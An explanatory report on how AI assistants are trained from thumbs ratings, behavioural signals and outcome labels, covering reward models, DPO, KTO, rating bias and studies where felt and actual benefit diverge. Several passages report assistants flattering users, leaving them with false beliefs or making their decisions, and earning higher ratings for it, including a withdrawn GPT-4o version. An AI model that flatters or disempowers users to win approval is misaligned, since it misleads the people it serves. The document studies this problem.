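# Implicit outcome signals and explicit ratings as training data for AI assistants

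## What are explicit ratings and implicit outcome signals, and how do they train a model?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model (a program that produces text) that its developer has trained further to answer people's requests. The *prompt* is what the user types, along with anything earlier in the conversation, and a *response* is one answer to it. The model gives every possible response to a prompt some probability, and the software draws one of them, so the same prompt can get different responses. Researchers call the model a *policy* when they think of it as a rule that turns prompts into probabilities over responses.

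Training an assistant means shifting those probabilities towards better responses, so the developer needs some record of which responses were better. Suppose a student asks an assistant to explain compound interest. The student might press the thumbs-up button under the explanation. This is an *explicit rating*, a judgement that a user or paid annotator gives by choice or on request. Or the student might ask the same question again in other words. The developer can guess the student's opinion from this behaviour without asking for it, and a label based on such a guess is an *implicit signal*. A label that records whether the student gets a compound interest problem right the next day is an *outcome signal*, because it is about what the user achieved or could do after the response. These labels can easily conflict. The student may well give a thumbs-up to a fluent explanation that contains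 a mistake, then get the problem wrong because of it.

### Opinion or performance, asked for or observed

The words "explicit" and "implicit" run two distinctions together. One of them is old in the study of software. In 1994 Nielsen and Levy, in *Measuring usability*, divided the measurable side of usability into subjective preference, meaning how much people like a system, and objective performance, meaning how capable they are at using it. The same split applies to an assistant: a label can record what the user thought of the response, or what the user could do with its help. The other distinction is about where the label comes from. A developer can ask for it, with a button or a form or a test, or can read it off things that the user was doing anyway. (For doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether the user would have done the same thing if nobody had been collecting labels.)

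| | Asked for | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Stars, thumbs, emoji reactions, a choice between two responses | Copying, rephrasing, most editing, return visits, praise or complaints in the next message |
| Performance | A comprehension quiz, a test task that an experimenter sets | Task completion, work that stays in use |

Opinions inferred from behavior are all guesses. Someone who copies an answer probably liked it, and someone who rewords a request probably disliked the reply. Someone who returns the next day probably found the assistant useful, but may simply have no alternative. Editing is harder to classify. When a user rewrites half of a drafted letter, the edits reflect an opinion of the draft, but the amount of text left unchanged can also be treated as a measure of the assistant's performance. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues,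 reports how often code edits made by Composer, Cursor's programming assistant, persist in the user's codebase, and how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up. The persistence rate is close to an outcome signal, although edits with unnoticed bugs also persist.

A quiz is hard to classify as either an explicit rating or an implicit outcome signal. It interrupts the user as a star rating does, but the answers show what the user understood, regardless of how they felt about the explanation. People who compare ratings with outcomes usually have thumbs ratings and task completion in mind, which differ both in what the label measures and in how the developer gets it. If training on one gives a better model than training on the other, either difference could be the reason.

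Papers define explicit and implicit feedback differently. *Feedback by Design* (2026) counts ratings and corrections as explicit, and clicks, skips and dwell time as implicit. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) counts corrections, praise, rewording and requests for clarification as implicit when they appear in the user's next message. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a Meta model on heart-emoji reactions and calls those reactions implicit, although the user has to press and hold a message and pick the heart.

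In this report, a deliberate reaction is an explicit rating, even if a paper calls it something else, because the user chose to express a judgement through a feature meant for that purpose. A correction or a reworded request is an implicit signal, because the user is trying to get the work done and the label comes from someone else's interpretation of what the user did. Praise typed into the chat is a borderline case, but it belongs with the implicit signals because a person or another model has to find and interpret it before it becomes a label.

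Automatic checks resemble outcome signals, but they test the response without involving a user. In mathematics, software can often check whether the final number matches the known answer. In programming, it can often run unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the intended one. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers turn such checks into training data, with a correct solution as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. Code can pass every test and still not be what the person needed, and a correct derivation can leave a student as confused as before. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues face the same problem when they build simulated environments for training Composer, and remark that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

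### From preferences to a policy

The standard way to train on human labels developed around comparisons. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 2020 project on summaries of Reddit posts, is a convenient example because the task is small. The researchers began with a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. They hired about 80 contractors to compare pairs of summaries of the same post and pick the better one. They used these choices to train a second network, the *reward model*, which takes a post and a summary and returns a number that is higher for summaries the contractors would tend to pick.

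The next step was reinforcement learning, in which the policy wrote a summary, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm made high-scoring summaries more likely, over a million rounds. The reward model was needed because eighty people could not have graded a million summaries on demand. In human evaluations, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way beat a 12-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation.

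The data for such a reward model are *preference pairs*: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer one response, but according to Lambert developers usually reduce this to a plain choice before training. To learn from the choices one needs an assumption about how scores relate to them, and the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person picks $y_w$ is

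$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores mean a coin flip. A lead of one point means a 73% chance and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

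The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged. A pair therefore doesn't show whether either response was good, and Lambert points out that the chosen one may simply be the less incorrect of the two. But because the same person judged both responses, using only the difference has the benefit of canceling out anything that person's generosity, tiredness or expertise adds equally to both scores.

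Most of what users leave behind does not come in pairs. A thumb, a copy or a finished task attaches to one response, and the label is a yes or a no, $z=1$ or $z=0$. The reward model then predicts the probability of a yes, $p = \sigma(r(x,y))$, and the loss is *binary cross-entropy*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} = -\big[\,z\log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\,\big].$$

The left-hand term counts only for yes labels and shrinks as $p$ approaches one, while the right-hand term counts only for no labels and shrinks as $p$ approaches zero. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when $p$ equals the actual share of yes labels for that prompt and response. Han and colleagues fitted their emoji reward model with this loss. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the ideal objective for learning from clicks and copies in the same form, but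 warn that a response nobody copied is not necessarily bad.

No terms cancel in this formula, so $p$ reflects everything that makes a yes more likely, including facts about the user that have nothing to do with the response. If the students who received a particular explanation of compound interest already half knew the subject, more of them will solve the problem the next day, and the explanation will look more effective than it was.

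With a reward model in hand, the developer could simply push the policy towards the highest scores. That goes wrong, because the reward model is a stand-in that rests on a limited number of judgements about a narrow range of text. OpenAI trained policies with different amounts of pressure towards a high score and asked the contractors to evaluate the summaries. Past a certain point, more optimisation made the summaries worse. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

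$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The objective is to maximize the average reward of the policy's responses minus $\beta$ times the drift, so $\beta$ sets how much is subtracted for each unit of drift. The drift is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each response the new policy produces, we divide its new probability by its old one and take the logarithm, and the divergence is the average of these logarithms. If training has changed nothing, the drift is zero.

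This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give along with its derivation:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/$\beta$), and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model answers the compound interest question with a bare formula 80% of the time and with a worked example 20% of the time, and the reward is 0 for the formula and 1 for the worked example. The worked example's probability rises to about 40% at $\beta = 1$, about 65% at $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. A response that the starting model would never give stays at zero, however high its reward.

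The formula also shows how much harm a bad label can do. If the reward model overrates a response by $\delta$, its odds against any correctly scored alternative rise by a factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. An error of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 1.2 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 7.4 at $\beta = 0.1$.

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text and too expensive to compute, so developers either approach the optimum by reinforcement learning or find a way round it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, is a way round. They solve the formula above for the reward, which gives

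$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

and put this into the Bradley-Terry loss. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, and the developer can train straight from pairs with no separate reward model.

### What to do with a single outcome label

A line in a usage log might contain a prompt, the system's response, and a note that the user finished the task. The developer can fit a reward model to many such lines with the cross-entropy loss and then proceed as before, but other methods take fewer steps.

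The most direct method is to use the label as the reward. Cursor did this with Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the idea with a reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, which is better than showing nothing exactly when $p$ is above 25%. The reward Cursor used in practice is more complicated and takes account of the suggestion's size. Acceptance is an implicit signal but hardly an outcome, though a finished task could be rewarded in the same way.

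This route is difficult because the update rule holds only for suggestions from the current version of the policy, so after each update Cursor had to send the new model to users and wait for their reactions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain put one round at 1.5 to 2 hours. Outcomes take longer to observe than a keypress. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, writing about Composer, expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as assistants take on longer jobs, because the user will be judging a complete result.

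A simpler method is filtering, in which the developer keeps the responses after which users succeeded, discards the rest, and trains the model to imitate what is left, as it would imitate human-written examples. A reward model can also select the responses. Han and colleagues had the policy generate four candidate responses to a prompt and used the one the reward model selected for the update. Filtering wastes the failed responses, but one variant trains on them too. The developer puts a "good" or "bad" tag in front of every response during training and supplies the "good" tag when the model is in use. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared this variant with DPO using annotated preference data, and the variant performed significantly worse than DPO once the models reached 13 billion parameters.

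Developers can also turn outcome labels into preference pairs and train on them with the Bradley-Terry loss or DPO. They take two responses to the same prompt, one with a good outcome and one with a bad outcome, and mark the good one as preferred. This is straightforward with ratings, and Lambert describes a common recipe of pairing the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. In a usage log, however, each user saw only one response, so the two outcomes in a pair normally come from different people. The loss still takes the difference between two scores, but the effects of personal differences no longer cancel out. If the student who got the worked example was also the better mathematician, the pair may favour the worked example because of that student's ability.

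Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) to train a policy from single responses labelled "desirable" or "undesirable", without preference pairs. The method measures how much more probable a response has become than it was under the starting model, and compares this increase with a baseline for the policy as a whole. Training pushes the increase above the baseline for desirable responses and below it for undesirable ones, and the developer can weight the two labels differently. When the researchers split $n$ preference pairs into $2n$ separate labels, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples, which is useful where successes are scarce. However, the labels in the main comparisons recorded people's judgements of text, not what readers could do afterwards.

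## How well do explicit ratings track whether the user was helped?

Most of the methods above learn from people's opinions of a text. That would be enough if those opinions tracked how much the text helped them, and sometimes they do. But researchers who measured both have several times found that people preferred the version that helped them less.

### What a user can judge on the spot

A thumbs-up pressed right after reading an answer mixes the user's prediction of whether it will help with their reactions to its other qualities. For example, a student who has just read an explanation of compound interest knows whether it was easy to follow, whether its tone was friendly, and whether it agreed with what they already believed, but can only predict whether it will help with tomorrow's problem.

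How much a user has to predict when rating a response depends on the request. Someone who asked for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see whether the total looks right. Someone who asked how to word a message to an estranged brother may wait weeks to find out how it went, and someone who got a confident false answer about history may never learn that it was false.

A crude model makes the difficulty clearer. Write the rating of a response $y$ as

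$$R(y) = E(y) + F(y),$$

where $E$ is how pleasant the response was to receive and $F$ is the user's forecast of its later benefit. Call the actual later benefit $B(y)$. If users' forecasts are right on average and merely noisy, the developer can collect more ratings and the noise will cancel. Now suppose a demanding explanation beats an easy one by 2 points of later benefit, is less pleasant by 1 point, and students expect it to be better by only half a point. The demanding explanation loses by half a point in the average rating, and it would still lose with a million raters. Things get worse if students take ease itself as a sign that they are learning, because then the forecast favours the easy explanation too.

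Pleasantness has value in its own right, so counting it is reasonable, but it's a mistake to read the whole sum as a measure of $B$. One remedy is to ask for the rating only after the user has seen the consequences, which researchers call hindsight feedback.

### Felt learning and measured learning

Education researchers have the clearest evidence that people can judge the less helpful option to be more helpful. In 2019, Louis Deslauriers, Logan McCarty and colleagues published an experiment with physics students at Harvard. According to the Harvard Gazette, in the twelfth week of the course they randomly assigned half the class to an active learning session, in which students work on the material themselves, and the other half to a highly polished lecture. The groups swapped at a later class. Both groups covered identical content, and after each session the students filled in a survey and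 answered 12 multiple-choice questions. They felt they had learned more from the lectures but scored higher after the active sessions. Deslauriers called actual learning and the feeling of learning "strongly anticorrelated".

According to The Hechinger Report, the lecture students agreed more strongly both with "I enjoyed this lecture" and with "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture". In the model's terms, $E$ and $F$ were both higher for these students, while $B$ was lower. The researchers repeated the experiment the next semester and got the same result. Each student attended both kinds of session, so a difference in ability between the groups can't explain the result.

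In the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students answered similar questions but, unlike the Harvard students, felt they had learned more from the active sessions. The paper suggests that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning. The survey analysis in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* is consistent with the Harvard result. In classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, against 77% in classes with little. This is an association between existing classes, so it is weaker evidence than either experiment. Writing for TheScienceBreaker, Deslauriers and McCarty advise teachers to tell students that mental struggle is a sign of learning. If the advice works, part of the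 problem is a mistaken belief about effort, which a developer could also try to correct before asking for a rating.

A twelve-question quiz right after class is still a short-term outcome. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, followed students into later courses. They used records from the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to sections of its core courses and requires them to take the follow-on courses. The introductory calculus professors used the same syllabus and exam, and each graded one question for all the students, so a lenient professor could do little to raise the marks of their own class.

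Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor's students gained in calculus and in the later courses that required it. They ranked the professors on both measures and on their average student evaluations. The evaluations correlated at 0.36 with gains in calculus and at −0.31 with gains in later courses. The professor who ranked last for gains in later courses ranked sixth in student evaluations.

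The negative figure needs care because a professor one standard deviation better than average raised later results by only about 5% of a standard deviation, so students would have had to notice a very small difference. In an earlier version of the work, which covers all subjects, Carrell and West describe evaluations as poor predictors of later achievement, a milder finding than the reversal in calculus. Outcome labels can also mislead. In the same data, professors who ranked high for calculus results tended to rank low for later results, with a correlation of −0.68. Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason, but the professors had a copy of the exam in advance and some may have taught to it. Using the calculus exam as the outcome signal would have rewarded many of the same professors that students rated highly.

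### A writing assistant that worked better and felt worse

The closest equivalent for an AI assistant is a Microsoft Research study, *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026). In it, 297 American workers recruited online each wrote two professional briefs in an editor with a chat panel connected to GPT-5.3. One brief was about whether a city should give its employees a four-day week, and the other was about how a client company should launch hybrid working.

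For the first brief, 153 randomly chosen participants got two planning panels. After they typed a request, the first panel prompted them to specify the message, the reader, the effect they wanted and the scope. The second offered ways to break the task into parts, with options the AI generated for that request. The AI wrote a draft only after these steps. The other 144 participants had the same editor without the panels and could plan if they liked. Nobody had the panels for the second brief. Participants rated the AI's helpfulness right after the first brief, and about three days later the researchers asked them what topics they had written about.

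| With panels compared to without | First brief (panels on) | Second brief (panels off for all) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, model judge, 1–4 scale | +0.089 | +0.070 |
| Quality, human raters, 107 briefs | +0.440 | +0.433 |
| Recalled the topic after three days | 64.6% against 45.6% | 54.4% against 38.0% |
| Minutes spent | 27.8 against 16.4 | 10.8 against 10.6 |
| Mental load, 1–10 scale | 4.71 against 3.96 | 4.08 against 3.93 |
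| Rated helpfulness of the AI, 1–5 scale | −0.342 | not asked |
| Perceived control, 1–5 scale | −0.251 | not asked |

So the panels produced somewhat better briefs but a less satisfied user. The size of the improvement is uncertain. The human raters and the model judge, GPT-5.4, both favoured the panels on average, but they agreed only moderately about individual briefs, and the judge used a narrower part of the scale. The judge scored each brief on seven qualities after the researchers had removed headings and other formatting, which the human raters saw. On the 107 briefs that the human raters scored, the difference in the judge's scores for the first task was only 0.068, too small to distinguish from zero.

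The recall result is less certain. Only 159 people, about half of those invited, gave usable answers to the follow-up survey. The groups dropped out at nearly the same rate, and the result held when the researchers filled in the missing answers statistically. But the confidence interval for the odds of remembering the first topic is wide, from 1.2 to 21 times the control group's odds. Naming a brief's topic is also an easy test of recall, and the scoring gave credit to people who mixed up the two briefs. The researchers did not preregister the study, so there is no public record of which analyses they had planned.

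The participants were not necessarily wrong about helpfulness. They had spent eleven more minutes on the first brief, and some complained that they had to specify everything up front under time pressure. A person with a deadline could reasonably decide that a small gain in quality was not worth it. But participants couldn't compare versions of the interface, because each had written with only one when they were asked, and the benefit for the second brief and for memory had not yet appeared.

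The quality scores are also opinions, given by outsiders who used a scoring guide to rate the finished briefs. These two sets of explicit ratings disagree, so a developer who trained on the writers' ratings of the assistant would drop the panels, while one who trained on the outsiders' ratings of the briefs would keep them. Who gives the rating and what they rate can matter as much as the choice between opinion and performance.

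Users can also be wrong about whether an AI tool saved them time. Kewenig and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, in which experienced programmers worked on real tasks in open-source projects with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and today's are much stronger, so the slowdown shouldn't be taken as a measure of current tools. The misjudgement still matters because these were experts judging familiar work, and a thumbs-up for saving time would have rested on the same mistaken belief.

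### A like rate that predicted nothing

The comparisons so far are between groups, but a reward model learns from labels on individual responses, so those labels have to carry information about individual people's outcomes. Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) looked at this in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, a study of gratitude writing, a psychological exercise in which people write about what they are thankful for. The 401 participants wrote for at least fifteen minutes with help from GPT-4o and filled in well-being questionnaires before and after.

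About half of the participants got reflective questions beside the text, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby, and could rate each question thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The rest got suggested words or sentences that they could accept with the Tab key. Bui and colleagues then checked whether people who liked more of the questions, or accepted more of the suggestions, had larger gains in well-being.

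Neither the share of questions liked nor the share of suggestions accepted was significantly associated with changes in life satisfaction, emotional balance, gratitude or moral elevation (feeling uplifted by other people's goodness). The correlations ranged from −0.089 to 0.146 for questions liked and from 0.032 to 0.140 for suggestions accepted. Both shares did correlate with how highly people rated the system's user experience, at 0.331 for questions liked and 0.221 for suggestions accepted.

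This is weak evidence that no link exists. Only 110 people rated any question, and in a sample that small a correlation must reach roughly 0.19 to be statistically significant, even before correcting for testing many outcomes. They also liked about 86% of the questions they rated, so the ratings varied little. The outcomes came from questionnaires filled in minutes later, so the study compares people's opinions of the prompts with their reports about themselves. These data give no support for using the thumbs as a stand-in for well-being, though the thumbs were somewhat informative about whether people enjoyed the software.

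### Who leaves a rating

In most of these experiments the researchers put the main questions to everybody. In an ordinary product the ratings come from whoever feels like pressing the button. Even among the recruits of Bui and colleagues, who had the thumbs in front of them throughout the session, 89 of the 199 people in the question group never rated a single one. (A few of them reported that the assistant had failed to appear.)

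Low numbers alone would only make the average noisier. The damage comes from selection bias, when satisfied and dissatisfied users differ in their propensity to rate, meaning the probability that a given response draws a rating from them. Let $s$ be the share of users who would approve of a response if everybody answered, $a$ the propensity of those who approve and $b$ the propensity of those who don't. The share of positive ratings that the developer sees is

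$$\hat{s} = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, they cancel and $\hat{s} = s$, even if only one user in a thousand rates. Now suppose that 80% of users approve of a response, and that 1% of those users rate it, compared with 3% of the others. The developer sees 57% approval. If 70% of users approve of a second response, and both groups are equally likely to rate it, the developer sees 70%. The developer would therefore train towards the worse response, and a larger sample would only make the developer more confident in the mistake.

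Volunteers may also rate carelessly or react to something other than the text. eBay shoppers' star ratings of machine-translated product titles were too unreliable to improve the translations. Paid annotators avoid the selection problem because they rate whatever the developer gives them. But an annotator comparing two explanations of compound interest usually has no such problem to solve, and so knows even less than the student about whether an explanation helped.

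The largest study of volunteered ratings covered here is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They studied conversations with Claude for what they call *disempowerment potential*, meaning the potential to leave a user with false beliefs, with moral judgements handed over to the AI, or with important personal decisions effectively made by the AI. To study user approval, they used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and had a Claude model grade the severity of each kind of potential.

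Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This held for all three kinds and across subject areas, so more generous ratings from people who discuss relationships than from people who debug code do not fully explain the difference. A developer who trained directly on these ratings would reward such conversations. This danger became public in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o for flattering its users.

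The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Approval was again above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief from the assistant, and most of these users had not discovered the problem before they rated. Approval was far below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its judgement against their own values. These users had discovered the problem before rating, and some who had sent messages drafted by the AI wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me".

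That fits the idea that a rating tracks harm once the user can see it, but part of the contrast comes from the method. The classifier often identified the second group by their expressions of regret, and people who express regret will naturally press thumbs-down. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Sharma and colleagues also point out that the people who choose to rate differ from ordinary users and may over-report problems. As models make fewer basic mistakes, complaints about them become rarer, so emotional conversations may make up a larger share of the feedback without becoming more common in real use.

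Reward models are not trained only on raw thumbs ratings, so the same team also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the replies that the preference model scored highest. This did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. The preference model had apparently not learned the bias toward such replies found in the thumbs ratings, but it did not correct the behaviour either.

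### When ratings and outcomes agree

Ratings track helpfulness better when users find out quickly whether the help was any good. In a preregistered experiment, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, asked 114 people to watch 24 changing numbers from four delivery drones and click on any that became critical, while a voice assistant called out problems. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds. For one group, the assistant announced problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of time. For the other group, it shortened alerts when the listener could fill in the rest from an earlier briefing, and used the time saved to mention problems the briefing had left out.

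People with the second assistant caught 85.8% of the problems, against 78.5% with the first. They also rated their assistant helpful in 92.9% of scenes, against 83.8%. The ratings probably rose with performance because participants who heard an alert could look at the number and see at once that the assistant was right about something they had missed. Nobody saw a score, so the ratings did not echo one.

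The ratings agreed only with how people performed during the scene. When Das and colleagues asked participants immediately afterwards which readings had become critical, the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone using the ratings to choose an assistant would choose correctly for an operator who only has to react in time, but would expect an advantage that didn't exist for one who has to brief the next shift. The figures are also group averages, so they don't show whether a person's rating of a particular scene matched their success in it.

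Bui and colleagues found a similar pattern in the gratitude study when they compared the two kinds of help overall. Participants rated the sentence suggestions higher than the reflective questions for usability and user experience, and the suggestions also produced larger gains in positive feelings. Gains in life satisfaction did not differ. A product team choosing between the designs would have done reasonably well by asking people which they liked, even though individual thumbs ratings and acceptances did not predict how much the person who gave them benefited. Averages over many users can support a choice between two systems even when the individual labels are too poor to train on.

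Some qualities depend on the opinion of the person concerned, such as whether a reply was condescending, whether a poem is any good, or whether someone felt comfortable enough to ask an embarrassing medical question. No later test could overrule that opinion. The quality of a gratitude letter is also a matter of opinion. One participant in the study found the suggested sentences "more fake and inauthentic" and wanted the letter to be in their own words, and 8% of those who commented raised similar worries. About one in five mentioned, without being prompted, that they liked being free to ignore the assistant. Ratings of these qualities can still come from an unrepresentative group of users, but users don't have to predict anything to give them, so right after the response is a good time to ask.

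Behaviour would have been a poor substitute for asking people here. The more suggestions they accepted, the less they felt that the text was theirs (a correlation of −0.429), no doubt partly because the AI had written more of it. A developer who counted each accepted suggestion as approval would have tended to record people with a weaker sense of authorship as more satisfied.

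## What can user behaviour reveal about whether a response worked?

Developers use behaviour mainly because there is so much of it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of chats between 372 Google programmers and the coding assistant in the company's internal editor. The programmers left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns. The researchers also used a language model to classify the mood of each follow-up message, which gave them a positive or negative label for about 8%. These labels are guesses, since someone who rewords a prompt may be fixing a mistake in their own question rather than reacting to a bad response.

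### The next message

A follow-up message is unusually informative because it can contain the reason for a complaint. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a plain yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and objects. The paper's method shows the model the objection and checks how the probability of each word in its original answer changes. Training then reinforces the words that became more probable, so the label applies to individual words as well as the whole answer.

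Sorting messages into kinds is more common. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi did this by hand for 109 conversations. They labelled each message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback, such as asking for something the response had left out. Some of the conversations came from WildChat, which contains logs from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their chats. The rest came from LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare models.

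In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages and 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards contained feedback. In LMSYS, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Negative feedback was common in later messages, and praise was rare.

These shares overstate how often users give feedback. All the conversations had a second message, whereas Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, found that 63% of conversations in a much larger English-language sample from WildChat stopped after one. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier project that had already found feedback in each of them. A request for missing information counts as negative feedback even if the user liked the answer and wanted more.

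Liu and colleagues also looked for reasons behind the feedback. Refusals explain little of it, since the models refused in fewer than 3% of cases and about equally often before praise, before complaints and in general. Poor prompts may explain some complaints in LMSYS, where the prompts that led to negative feedback were slightly worse than average, but there was no such difference in WildChat. The praise was more worrying. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average in both collections, because some users thanked the model for answering a request it should have refused. In LMSYS, some praised it to encourage it to go further. (Training on the negative feedback gave mixed results.)

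Automatic labelling adds its own errors. Two of the researchers agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback they had marked, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. It is a small, old model, so a current one would probably do better.

*PersonaForge* (2026) uses a cruder method with more obvious problems. It counts a correction whenever a later message contains an expression from a list that includes "wrong", "try again", "error" and "fix", so it would count a message from a programmer who is happy with one answer and asks the assistant to fix the next bug. Nam and colleagues had a similar problem with pasted error messages, which their model often misclassified as bad temper, so they used a second prompt to separate the programmer's own words from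 the pasted text. The resulting labels matched human judgement in 75% of a hand-checked sample, with 85% for negative messages and 69% for positive ones. These figures measure how accurately the method identified the mood of a message, and Nam and colleagues point out that a programmer can be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand.

Repeated requests are ambiguous too. The labelling guidelines in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) sensibly separate requests to redo an answer from requests to continue it, such as "keep going". But they also count a repeated request with a small change as a sign that the earlier output was unsatisfactory. Their example is a user who asks for an email apologising for missing a meeting because of traffic, then asks for the same email with a car accident as the reason. The first email may have been fine, and the user may have wanted a different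 excuse.

Researchers disagree about whether a change of topic means the response worked. Chugh, Mone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics*, treat a follow-up that does not try to repair the last answer as a sign that the user got what they wanted. *TRACE* (2026), a system for diagnosing failures of AI agents, treats an abrupt change of topic as a hint that the user gave up. Liu and colleagues count moving on as no feedback. A student who goes from compound interest to the French Revolution may have understood the explanation or given up on it. The log looks the same either way, so leaving such turns unlabelled seems safest.

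### Does an intervention lead to a better response?

When a user asks for a change and the assistant makes it, the second response ought to be better than the first. If so, a developer gets a preference pair without anyone having rated anything. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, write this premise down. Let $R_u(y, x_0)$ be user $u$'s satisfaction with response $y$ to the original request $x_0$, and let $Y_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$ be the responses just before and just after the user steps in. Then

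$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_u(Y_t, x_0) - R_u(Y_{t-1}, x_0)\;\big|\;\text{the user's message contains feedback}\big] > 0.$$

This is a claim about the average, and the paper lists three kinds of exception. The model may misunderstand the feedback, the user's message may move the task forward without asking for a revision, or the user's goals may change. If the goals change, the new response can suit the user well and still be a poor answer to $x_0$.

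UPSHIFT personalises a model on the premise that users are happier with responses after they intervene. For each of a user's past conversations, it subtracts the model's internal representation of the first response from that of a later one. It averages these differences and adds the average to the model's internal activity when that user asks something new. The adjusted responses won more comparisons than the unadjusted ones, but the 40 users were simulated and another language model judged the comparisons. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the premise holds for real users.

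Liu and colleagues come closer to testing the premise on real conversations. They took LMSYS conversations in which a user had given negative feedback, and had a reward model compare the assistant's responses before and after it. The later response won 58% of the time when the reward model could see the feedback, but only 25% of the time when it saw the original request alone. The 58% figure suggests that feedback helped only a little more often than not with these older assistants, though the judge was a reward model rather than the user. The 25% figure suggests that if developers build preference pairs this way but discard the feedback message, the response marked as better will often be a worse answer to the original request.

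### When the user does nothing

Most of the time a developer has no complaint or correction to work with. Copying is a useful example, because software can record it easily and people seldom copy text that they have no use for. But a satisfied user may not copy anything. Suppose a share $s$ of users are satisfied with a response, satisfied users copy it with propensity $c$, and dissatisfied users never copy it. Then the share of users who copy is $sc$, and among those who don't copy, the share who were satisfied is

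$$\frac{s(1-c)}{1-sc}.$$

Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with the response they get, 30% of those users copy it, and dissatisfied users never do. The log then contains copies from 24% of users. A developer who labelled every uncopied response as bad would be wrong about 74% of the time, because that share of the remaining users were satisfied. Researchers call this kind of data *positive-unlabelled* because it contains some positive labels and many unlabelled cases, but no certain negatives.

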